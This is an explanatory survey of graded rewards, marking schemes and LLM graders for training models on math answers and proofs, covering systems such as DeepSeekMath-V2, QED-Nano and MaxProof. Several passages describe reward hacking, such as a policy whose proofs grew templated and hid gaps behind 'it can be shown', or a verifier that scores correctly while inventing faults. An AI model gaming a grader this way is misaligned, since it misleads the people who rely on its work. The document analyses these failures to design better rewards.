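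Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, build a checklist of errors from a model's own failed solutions. A language model reads these solutions, with the correct answers where available, and extracts errors that are likely to ruin a solution. The checklist contains about 250 errors and covers a whole field, such as competition mathematics. To mark a new solution, a judge picks the keywords that fit it and checks only the errors filed under them. The reward is 0 if any error applies and 1 otherwise, so a detailed scheme can still produce a binary reward.

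### Methods the scheme didn't foresee

A marking scheme based on a reference solution assigns marks to the steps in that solution. The USAMO scheme accepts two proofs of the lemma, one by Rolle's theorem and one by Descartes' rule of signs, because the reference solution contains both. The scheme sets aside no marks for a proof that avoids the pigeonhole argument.

One remedy is to keep the scheme but give the grader some freedom. Ma and colleagues told their human experts to treat the scheme as a reference, not a rigid checklist. Their instructions for model graders include a flexible version, in which the grader maps a valid alternative to checkpoints of equal value, and a strict version, in which the grader penalises any deviation. The flexible version works well in principle for a complete proof, which earns 7. An incomplete proof by an unfamiliar route is harder to mark, because the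 grader has to estimate how much work remains without knowing how the proof would end.

Mang and colleagues instead prompt for marking schemes that have no separate criteria for particular methods and divide 10 marks among parts that any solution should have. In the prompt's example, a proof that four points form a square, a student earns 1 mark for stating a strategy, 6 for verifying the properties it needs and 3 for drawing the conclusion. The student may use sides, angles or diagonals, but must establish enough conditions to prove the shape is a square. Showing only that all four sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because the shape could be another rhombus. The prompt also requires criteria to describe something observable, such as writing the distance formula correctly, and forbids words such as "rigor".

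A similar scheme for the AIME problem might give 1 mark for a workable strategy, 4 for the values of n, 2 for showing that there are no others and 3 for a justified conclusion. Solution B would earn perhaps 1 + 2 + 1 + 0, since it finds two values and has most of the argument that would rule out others. Solution C, the trial and error, would earn 1 + 4 + 0 + 2. The earlier scheme followed the factoring route and gave very different marks:

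| Solution | Factoring scheme, out of 7 | Advantage | Method-neutral scheme, out of 10 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +1.31 | 10 | +1.28 |
| B | 5 | +0.61 | 4 | −0.34 |
| C | 1 | −0.79 | 7 | +0.47 |
| D | 0 | −1.14 | 0 | −1.42 |

The method-neutral scheme restores the signs that the binary reward gave B and C. Moving a few more marks to the proof that no other values exist would reverse them again. Under partial credit, the weights in the scheme determine whether the update favours B's algebra or C's complete list, and in practice another language model usually sets them.

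### A trained grader for problems with answers

The Rubric Reward Model of Mang and colleagues is a 4-billion-parameter grader that uses these method-neutral schemes. Its purpose is to catch false positives. They built it in three phases:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scheme for each problem. The researchers dropped problems where Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference, which reduced 10,000 sampled problems to about 9,000.
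2. A small model trained with the binary reward and Gemini itself wrote solutions, and Gemini marked each from 0 to 10 using the scheme. In a manual check of 1,320 marks, 12 were too high and 7 too low.
3. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned to reproduce these marks, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with PPO.

The reward in the last phase is

R = 1 − |s_pred − s_target| / 10

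where s_pred is the small model's mark and s_target is Gemini's. If Gemini gave 7, a prediction of 6 earns 0.9 and a prediction of 2 earns 0.5. The finished grader writes an analysis of the solution before giving its mark.

Of the solutions the new grader gave 0, 98.2% were false positives, but so were 17.6% of those it gave full marks. As a detector of false positives, it had an F1 score of 0.69. This score combines the share of false positives caught with the share of flagged solutions that are false positives. A step grader scored 0.38, and an ordinary Qwen3-4B given a list of the six kinds of fault scored 0.55. The comparison favours the new grader somewhat, since only it had trained on Gemini's marks for this purpose. Detection was best when the researchers counted every solution below full marks as a false positive. This uses the grader as a binary verifier, so the F1 score doesn't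 show that its intermediate marks are useful.

They then trained a policy, also starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, for 200 steps of PPO with eight rollouts per problem, once with the binary reward and once with the grader's mark, keeping everything else the same. The main measure is Verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts reaches the right answer by sound reasoning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it was 26.7% (8 problems) with the binary reward and 62.6% (about 19) with the graded one. The share of problems with at least one right answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound, was also higher with the graded reward, at 84% compared with about 58%.

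Gemini 2.5 Pro did the verifying. It had also written the schemes and the marks that trained the grader, so the policy may have learned to write in a way that Gemini likes. To test for this, human annotators judged 859 solutions themselves:

| Humans judged the solution | Trained with binary reward: Gemini accepted | Trained with graded reward: Gemini accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 210 of 251 (84%) | 252 of 304 (83%) |
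| Unsound | 8 of 152 (5%) | 1 of 153 (1%) |

Gemini was strict with both policies and, if anything, more lenient towards unsound solutions from the policy trained on the binary reward, which is good evidence that it didn't favour the other policy. The absolute figures are less certain, because a problem passes under Pass@1024 if Gemini accepts even one solution. If Gemini independently accepted 3% of unsound solutions, a problem with 24 of them would have about an even chance of passing without any sound solution. Its mistakes on a single problem are probably not independent, which makes such a false pass less likely.

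Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, while harmless errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute that rise to longer and more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small slips. But they did not count solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the scheme, reasoning that the reward could not correct those. If the policy had learned to write miracle steps that such a grader misses, the count of 50 would not include them.

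The experiment shows that this reward worked much better than checking answers, but it doesn't show why. The graded run differed from the binary run in three ways, because its reward judged the reasoning, drew on a much stronger model's knowledge and allowed intermediate marks. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the scheme from that of Gemini's ability as a teacher. They ruled out a comparison with Gemini scoring steps directly because it would take about 200 calls per problem, for ten solutions of twenty steps each. Asking Gemini for one mark per solution, without a scheme, would take about ten calls.

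### DeepSeekMath-V2: are the faults real?

A proof has no final answer to compare, so the reward depends entirely on the grader. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) uses only three marks. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally correct one with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a severe omission scores 0. The criteria are the same for every problem, and the grader sees no reference solution. The incomplete USAMO proof would score 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the grader treats the unfinished lemma as a minor or a severe omission.

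The grader, which they call a verifier, has to list a proof's faults before scoring it. Experts scored proofs for the initial training data, and the verifier earned

R_format · R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s′ is the verifier's score, s is the expert's, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. This reward has a loophole because it doesn't depend on the faults in the list. If the expert gives the USAMO proof 0.5, a verifier that also gives 0.5 earns the full reward even if it objects to the valid pigeonhole argument.

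To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults exist and justify the score. Experts supplied the training data for this too, by rating the verifier's analyses. The verifier's reward became

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. Because the terms multiply, a correct score with invented faults now earns nothing. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier supplied these ratings as well as the training reward, so some of the rise may reflect its own preferences. *AdvancedMathBench*, a later project on proof checking, takes a similar approach: *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier whose reward depends on how well its analysis agrees with an expert's.

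The policy that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward is

R = R_format · (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), with R_Z = R_score(s′, s) · R_meta(Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof, s′ is now the score that the policy gives itself, and Z is its written self-analysis. Some cases show what this encourages:

| Proof | Self-analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Claims 1, and is sound | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
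| Minor gaps | Admits 0.5 and names the gaps | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | Claims 1, and the meta-verifier rates it 0 | 0.38 |
| Fatal error | Admits 0 and names the error | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Claims 1 | 0 |

Under these weights, a better proof raises the reward more than an honest self-analysis does, but honesty always helps. It matters most on problems that the policy can't solve. If all the proofs in a group score 0 and half of the self-analyses are correct about this, that half get a reward of 0.24 and the rest get 0. GRPO, the training algorithm, turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. The policy still learns to recognise a failed proof, even though the group teaches it nothing about proving the theorem.

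As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets a 1. The program discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

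The final model scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, then revised the best ones in up to 16 rounds of 512 new proofs. The scores reflect this extensive search as well as the training, so they are weak evidence of how well the three-level reward trained the policy.

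Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, reused this reward to train NVIDIA's Nemotron models but dropped the self-analysis term, so that only the proof's score counted. Their system took part officially in the 2026 IMO and scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. A system can therefore do well without the term, although theirs also included models not trained with this reward and its own large search. They used the three-level scale in training and search, but used marks from 0 to 7 to choose which finished proof to submit.

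### QED-Nano: a small judge with a detailed scheme

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained QED-Nano, a policy with only 4 billion parameters, on about 5,000 olympiad problems with marking schemes much like the USAMO one. Gemini 3 Pro wrote each scheme in advance, listing checkpoints worth 7 points in total, deductions, and things that earn no points. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, applied the schemes during training. In preliminary tests it did nearly as well as the 120-billion-parameter version using more reasoning, and its speed matters because every rollout has to wait for a mark. Qwen3 models of similar size couldn't reliably apply every item in a scheme.

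The expensive model runs once per problem, and the cheap one runs once per rollout. This division of labour relies on the scheme to make the judge's task easier. Checking whether a proof shows that two polynomials share a zero coefficient is easier than finding the gap in an unfamiliar proof.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including incorrect ones. They then used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, leaving out problems that the original model either solved at least 70% of the time or never solved. During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote its reasoning in shorter segments. After each segment, another model summarised the progress so far, and the policy continued from the summary. This helps a small model use a long reasoning budget. The results, in percent, were:

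| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With search at test time | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

The first two benchmarks test proofs and the third tests final answers. On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all of the improvement before search came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added half a point, which is within the noise. On ProofBench, Ma and colleagues' collection, reinforcement learning added 11.6 points. The training schemes and the judge's prompt follow ProofBench's design, so the policy may have learned its marking style as well as better mathematics. But marking style can't explain the 10-point rise in accuracy on final answers, which came without any training on answer-only problems.

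Some of the gain may have come from shorter rollouts rather than from the marks for mathematics. After imitation learning, the model often wrote rambling solutions hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Early in reinforcement learning, about 60% of its rollouts hit the token limit before finishing, and further training shortened them. A binary reward might have done the same, since it would give an unfinished proof no credit.

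Qu and colleagues checked for reward hacking by having an experienced evaluator read a sample of proofs. The evaluator agreed with the automated marks on most problems, found one large discrepancy on a problem from the 2025 IMO, and saw no clear sign of deliberate exploitation. The automated marks came from Gemini 3 Pro, the judge used for the benchmarks, so the check is less informative about GPT-OSS-20B, the weaker judge used to train the policy.

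### MaxProof: fewer false positives, more rejected proofs

The Chinese company MiniMax designed its proof training to avoid giving high marks to flawed proofs. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this should be the main priority of a reward for proofs, even if it rejects more good ones as a result.

In a single update, marking a flawed proof too high is as harmful as marking a sound proof too low. If eight flawed proofs deserve 2 out of 7 and the grader gives one of them a 7, that proof has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If eight sound proofs deserve 7 and the grader gives one of them a 2, the advantages have the same sizes and opposite signs. Over many updates, marking too high is worse. The policy learns to write more of what earned a high mark, so a flaw the grader misses becomes more common, and the grader misses it more often. A sound argument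 that the grader wrongly rejects becomes rarer, and so does the mistake. The policy still loses a valid method, which can be serious if the grader rejects everything unusual.

MiniMax had seen this happen when it trained M2, its previous generation of models, against a single judge with a marking scheme. *MaxProof*, MiniMax's own account of the project, reports that the share of proofs with a high training score but a low score from an independent grader rose from 2.9% to 8.0% during the run. The typical proof grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters. Proofs came to share the same headings and opening phrases, and had "it can be shown" where the hard part of the argument belonged. In the USAMO problem, such a proof might state the lemma without proving it, between two correct paragraphs.

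The verifier for the next generation, M3, works in four layers:

1. Fixed rules give 0 to empty, endlessly repetitive or overlong proofs.
2. A language model rewrites the rest in a uniform format, without stock openings, step headings or "verification" sections.
3. Three judges score the result. Two of them use a marking scheme based on a reference solution, and the third looks for errors without one.
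4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

If the judges gave the incomplete USAMO proof 4, 5 and 2, its reward would be the lowest score, 2 out of 7. Taking the lowest score does not penalise the policy for the judges' general strictness, because subtracting the group's average cancels any reduction that applies equally to every proof in the group. It does change how proofs are rewarded when the judges disagree.

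Requiring full marks from all three judges can greatly reduce false positives. Suppose each judge independently gives full marks to 10% of flawed proofs and 90% of sound ones. All three then give full marks to only 0.1% of flawed proofs and 73% of sound ones. False positives fall by a factor of 100, but rejections of sound proofs nearly triple, from 10% to 27%. The pipeline behind *AdvancedMathBench* applies the same principle to a single model, accepting a proof only if it passes all eight of the model's checks.

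Real judges aren't independent, so they may all miss the same flaw. In the 2026 IMO run of Moshkov and colleagues, both the search's own verifier and a separate panel of models put the total at about 32 points, against the official 30. The excess was all on Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point per problem. The researchers attribute this to a blind spot shared by the models, which more votes from similar models can't remove. The third judge in MaxProof may help a little, since it can't make mistakes that come from the scheme.

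Chen and colleagues use the score as an outcome reward for the whole proof because they consider step labels for proofs too noisy. They also discard any group of proofs whose scores are nearly equal, since a small difference in score is more likely to come from grader noise than from a difference in quality.

With search at test time, M3 scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO and 36 of 42 on the 2026 USAMO. With one attempt per problem, it scored 27 and 26, according to Engineer's Codex's *Generate, Critique, Repair*, so search added 8 and 10 points. In a typical configuration, the search starts with 32 proofs and checks each four times. In each of up to 10 rounds, it then makes a local repair and a fresh rewrite of each of four top proofs, for at most 112 proofs per problem. The search stops early only when at least two proofs pass every check, because a single perfect score could be a false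 positive. A knockout tournament then picks the proof to submit.

### Comparing the three systems

| | DeepSeekMath-V2 | QED-Nano | MaxProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for a proof | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 7, lowest of three judges |
| Criteria | Same for every problem | Written for each problem | Written for each problem, plus one judge without them |
| Reference solutions | Not needed | Needed to write the schemes | Needed to write the schemes |
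| Grader in training | Specially trained, at first on expert labels | Small open model, used as it is | External frontier models |

The main attraction of DeepSeek's approach is that it needs no reference solutions, so it can extend to problems that nobody has solved. But it requires the most work in advance, because experts have to mark both proofs and analyses before automatic labelling can take over. MiniMax chose external judges partly because its own models weren't yet good enough at verification to follow DeepSeek. Its pipeline needs a rewriting call and three judging calls for nearly every proof, which MiniMax acknowledges noticeably slows training.

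QED-Nano uses the least compute for grading. Its main training set-up used seven machines to generate proofs and four to update the policy. Grading can be a small part of the compute even for a large policy. Moshkov and colleagues used 272 machines with four processors each, and only 16 of the machines ran the judge. Search at test time takes a lot of compute in all of these systems. For QED-Nano, it raised the average from about 94,000 tokens per problem to 2 million.

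None of the three isolates the effect of intermediate marks. MiniMax gives the usual argument for them, that partly correct proofs in a group can still differ in useful ways, but its improved verifier also added judges, rewrote the proofs and took the lowest score. DeepSeek's generator learned from self-assessment as well as proof scores, and QED-Nano's reinforcement learning combined marks with a new way of organising long reasoning. A direct test would keep the grader, problems and training method the same, and train one policy on the full range of marks and another on a reward of 1 for full marks and 0 otherwise. QED-Nano would be convenient for this test because its policy is small and its training data and code are public.

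## How do we know that a grader's marks are right?

Every system in the previous section trains on marks from a language model, so its results depend on whether those marks are right. To check them, experts first mark a set of solutions, some of them twice to measure how closely the experts agree. The grader then marks the same solutions. If its marks are close to the experts', the next step is to test whether they identify the best of several attempts. The final test is to train a policy on the marks and examine the result, and a grader can fail this test even after passing all the others.

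### Expert marks

Ma and colleagues went through most of these stages for olympiad proofs. Their ProofBench collection has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote one proof per problem, for a total of 435. Experts with Putnam or national-olympiad experience marked the proofs from 0 to 7, guided by a marking scheme for each problem. Two experts independently marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. They discussed any larger difference until they agreed.

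That figure probably overstates how well experts agree about partial credit. The median mark was only 1, and it is easy to agree that a proof deserves no credit. The experts could also look at an AI judgement before deciding, which may have brought their marks closer to each other's and to an AI grader's. Even so, one in eight pairs of marks differed by two points or more, so a grader that gives a proof 5 where an expert gave 6 hasn't clearly made a mistake.

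Expert marks can also be plainly wrong. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 expert-marked solutions, that experts had marked as fully correct and a model had rejected. In 8 of 10 such rejections, Gemini 3 Pro had found a critical error that the experts missed. GPT-5 had found a critical error in 9 of 20, and minor errors in another 9. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The researchers were testing their own verification method and looked only at rejections, so these numbers don't give the overall rate of expert error. But they suggest that a strong grader can lose points for being right, much as PHYBench's program took points off models for correct formulas.

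### Three measures of agreement

The four solutions to the AIME problem can illustrate the usual measures. Suppose an expert gives them the marks from the factoring scheme, and two graders mark them too:

| | Expert | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Solution B | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Solution C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Solution D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.75 | 0.75 |
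| Bias | | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | 0.67 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference from the expert's mark, ignoring its direction. Bias is the average difference with its sign, so a positive bias means that the grader is generous. The rank correlation here is Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of solutions to the same problem, counts the pairs that the grader puts in the expert's order, subtracts the pairs it reverses, and divides by the total. Grader Y gets five of the six pairs right and reverses A and B, so τ = (5 − 1)/6. (Ma and colleagues use a version that adjusts for ties.)

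Graders X and Y have the same mean absolute error, and Y has less bias, but X is the better grader for GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean mark and so cancels out generosity towards the whole group. The expert's marks give A an advantage of +1.31 and B +0.61. X's marks give similar advantages, +1.18 and +0.78, but Y's give +0.82 and +1.15, so the update would reinforce B's incomplete list of cases more strongly than A's complete one.

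### What the grader needs to see

Ma and colleagues tested six models as graders, with and without a reference solution and the marking scheme. The results for o3, the strongest overall, were:

| What o3 saw besides the proof | Mean absolute error | Bias | Within one mark | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% | 0.44 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% | 0.48 |
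| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% | 0.50 |

Without either document, o3 was a poor grader. At least half of the expert marks were 0 or 1, so a program that gave every proof a 1 would also have been within one mark at least half the time. With both documents, o3's error fell by more than 40%, and its marks, which had been 0.92 too high on average, were no longer inflated.

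The rank correlation (τ) improved much less, from 0.44 to 0.50. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.50 means the grader puts three out of four pairs in the right order. So for o3, the documents mainly corrected the level of the marks, which matters less for GRPO than their order. Weaker graders gained more, with DeepSeek-R1's τ rising from 0.10 to 0.45 when it was given a marking scheme.

The missing context did more harm than adding the same number of marks to every proof would have. Compared with o3 using both documents, o3 without them gave 1.7 marks more to weak proofs (0 to 2 marks) and 0.8 marks less to strong ones (5 to 7). Two proofs worth 1 and 6 would get about 2.7 and 5.2, which halves the gap between them and makes it easier for random error to reverse their order. One proof of a 2022 Putnam problem relied on an inequality that doesn't always hold. The grader with both documents gave it 1,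 while the grader without them called it essentially correct and gave it 7.

Some of the agreement came from using the same scheme as the experts. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini write new schemes, o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16, and when o3 wrote the schemes, it rose to 1.20. These errors are more realistic for training, where no expert has marked anything by the scheme in use. The rank correlation barely changed (0.52 and 0.46).

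How strictly a grader should follow the scheme depends on the model. With o3, instructions to accept valid alternatives gave a lower error than instructions to penalise any deviation (0.96 against 1.10). With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strict instructions gave the lower error (1.23 against 1.34) but a worse ranking.

The final version, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents and the flexible instructions, and takes the median of five runs. Its mean absolute error is 0.93. Averaging the runs instead gives a slightly higher error but the best ranking, with a τ of 0.58 compared with 0.51 for a typical single run. A designer choosing a training reward would probably prefer the average.

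ProofGrader's error of 0.93 on the main collection means little without knowing which proofs it marked. On proofs by two small models, its error was only 0.43, but about 70% of those proofs deserved 0, and the average deserved mark was around 0.85. A program that gave them all 0 would therefore have an error of about 0.85, which is lower than 0.93, even though GRPO would learn nothing from its marks.

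ProofGrader was more than one mark too generous on 10.8% of the ProofBench proofs and more than one mark too harsh on 12.2%. These errors nearly cancel in the bias. It overrated some proofs that had all the sections and lemmas expected by the marking scheme but relied on a false central claim. It underrated others that began with a wrong approach, abandoned it and then succeeded. An expert marks the final argument, but ProofGrader also penalised the abandoned one. A policy trained on these marks might learn from the generous errors to imitate the layout of a marking scheme, and from the harsh ones to avoid correcting itself in the written proof.

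Graders may also favour proofs by their own model. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 marks on average and slightly underrated o3's. But o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also marked Gemini's proofs more generously than o3's, so Gemini may have overrated its own proofs partly because they looked better than they were.

### University-level proofs

Olympiad problems come with detailed solutions and a marking tradition. Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, moved to university mathematics, with 272 problems in ten fields. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours scoring them on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven models then acted as graders, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had also written some of the proofs. If a score of 0.9 or more counts as a pass, three of them compare with the experts as follows:

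| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others.) DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancelled out. GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts most closely across fields, but about one in six of the proofs it passed was still flawed.

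The graders' bias also varied by field. Llama 4 Maverick overrated combinatorics proofs by 0.36 on average, while DeepSeek-V3 underrated complex analysis proofs by 0.14, perhaps because experts in that field accept routine steps without a derivation. In GRPO, such a bias does little harm if it affects every proof of a problem equally. A preference for a certain presentation is worse because it can raise some proofs of a problem above others. Two graders, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

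Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter scheme that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. The experts had not marked by this scheme, so a grader that followed it should have agreed with them noticeably less. The correlation with their scores only fell from 0.69 to 0.67, which suggests that the model mostly kept to its own standard. This doesn't contradict ProofBench, where the large improvement came from having a scheme at all. But it is a reason to doubt that the details of a scheme can be used to control a policy's behaviour.

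Intermediate marks seem to be the hardest to get right. *RefGrader*, a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader of olympiad solutions, found that the model reliably flagged incorrect solutions in a single pass but struggled to decide how much partial credit they deserved. A test that checks only whether a grader can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones wouldn't detect this weakness.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

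A verifier can reject a flawed proof because of a fault that isn't there. To measure how often this happens, *AdvancedMathBench* had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, recording where each one failed and why. A separate model then compared each verifier's analysis with the expert's, which is much easier than checking the proof from scratch. This model agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

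| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections gave reasons that didn't match the experts' analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 seldom rejected a proof correctly for the wrong reason, but mainly because it rejected so few proofs. A correct verdict with a bad reason still moves the update in the right direction on that proof if the reward is binary. The reason matters more for a graded reward, because the size of the deduction depends on which faults the grader found and how serious they are.

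GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or harmless notation as a serious error. Partial credit could make such mistakes smaller, since a grader can take off one point instead of all seven for a gap that may not matter.

Choosing a grader by how well it writes proofs doesn't ensure that its marks are right. Across 11 models and 31 shared problems, better proof writers rejected more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). Their overall verification scores correlated only weakly with their proof-writing ability (0.21).

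Training a verifier on reasons as well as verdicts seems to help it reject invalid proofs. In a test on 94 proofs outside the training set, a model trained only to give the right verdict rejected 67.3% of the invalid ones, and a model whose reward also depended on the analysis rejected 72.1%, a difference of only a few proofs. A later version, with more annotated examples and a requirement that all eight checks pass, rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of valid ones. This specialised verifier beat GPT-5.5, a stronger general model, on both counts.

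### Testing step graders

Benchmarks for step graders usually test whether the grader can find the first mistake in a solution. In ProcessBench, the best-known example, experts mark the earliest wrong step in each solution or record that there is none, and the step grader must give the same answer. The score is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on solutions with a mistake and its accuracy on correct ones. A grader that never reports a mistake gets 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, so its score is 0.

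The first mistake in a solution isn't always the one that makes the answer wrong. Suppose solution B had also miscopied a number early on but used the correct number afterwards. A first-error benchmark would count the step grader as right only if it reported this slip, and would give no credit for finding the incomplete list of pairs that caused the wrong answer. If a step grader chosen this way were used in a method such as VPPO, which stops giving partial credit at the first mistake, B could lose the reward for nearly all its good algebra because of a harmless slip.

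The experts for *AdvancedMathBench* therefore annotated the whole proof and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. The "right reasons" column above is the closest thing here to a current score for finding mistakes. It measures whether a model both locates and explains the mistakes, which the best models of mid-2026 did for only about 56% of invalid proofs. These are advanced proofs, so the figure is weak evidence of how well step graders do on school or competition problems.

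### Choosing the best of sixteen

A more practical test is to let the grader choose between solutions. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. For each problem, each grader picked the proof it had marked highest. The expert marks for ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for a binary evaluator's picks. Always picking the proof with the highest expert mark would average 4.62.

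Ma and colleagues take this as evidence for finer marks, because a binary evaluator can't distinguish a 5 from a 7 if it accepts both. But the two graders differed in more than the number of levels. ProofGrader had the marking scheme and a reference solution, and it combined five runs. The binary evaluators also used o3, but they had at most a reference solution. The fair comparison is with the study's graded evaluators that had equally little context. Ma and colleagues report that the binary evaluators generally did much worse than the graded ones, but the gap between 2.48 and 4.14 includes the effect of the marking scheme and the repeated runs.

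The binary baseline was also surprisingly weak. ProofBench contains exactly 29 problems from 2025, and o3's single proofs of those averaged about 2.8 marks. If they are the same problems, picking a proof at random would have done about as well as the binary evaluator. A perfect binary verifier would do far better, since it would find a complete proof whenever the group contained one and guess only when there was none. In the researchers' own example, the binary evaluator rejected a proof that contained a false claim but had received 6 out of 7 from an expert. A strict verifier should reject that proof, and doing so hurts the selection only when all the alternatives are worse.

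The test does show that ProofGrader as a whole is good at finding strong proofs. It also beat methods that compare proofs in pairs, including a full tournament, which needs 120 comparisons for 16 proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that combining individual judging of solutions with selection between them worked best.

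### From a fixed test to a training run

Selection depends only on which proof the grader ranks first, so a grader that ranks every proof correctly is ideal for it, however small the differences between its marks. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that correct ranking isn't enough for reinforcement learning, because the speed of learning also depends on the reward variance, meaning how widely the rewards spread over the answers that the policy actually gives to a problem. They show that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the limit is 10 times higher.

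The experiments tested this idea on general chat data, not mathematics. A large reward model served as the true reward, and a second version kept its ranking of answers but shrank the differences between their scores. A policy trained on this second version improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that correctly ranked only about 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. Across the seven rewards, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The advantage of the less accurate models was temporary, because with longer training on them the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

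GRPO changes this argument, because dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes any squeezing of the marks. Small differences are still a problem, but now because of noise. Suppose a grader's marks have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The grader will almost never put proofs worth 1 and 6 in the wrong order, but it will do so about 24% of the time for proofs worth 2 and 3. GRPO will then give the wrong order as much weight as it would have given the right one.

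Fixed tests tend to hide this difficulty. The three proofs of each ProofBench problem come from three different models, whereas the proofs in a training group come from one policy and are probably more alike. The spread of marks also depends on the policy. A scheme that gives different marks to a strong model's attempts may give 0 to every attempt by a weak one, which is why Razin and colleagues conclude that no reward model is best for all policies. Choosing problems by difficulty can help. After filtering QED-Nano's training problems this way, Qu and colleagues found that only 2–3% had no successful attempt among 16 rollouts.

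A more serious difficulty is that the policy changes in response to the grader. Suppose a grader gives five marks too many to proofs with a certain polished layout, and 1 proof in 100 has that layout. On a fixed test, this adds only 0.05 to the mean absolute error. In training, those proofs get high advantages. If each update raised the odds of that layout by 5%, more than half of the policy's proofs would have it after 100 updates. The grader's result on the fixed test would not change, because the proofs in that test came from other models.

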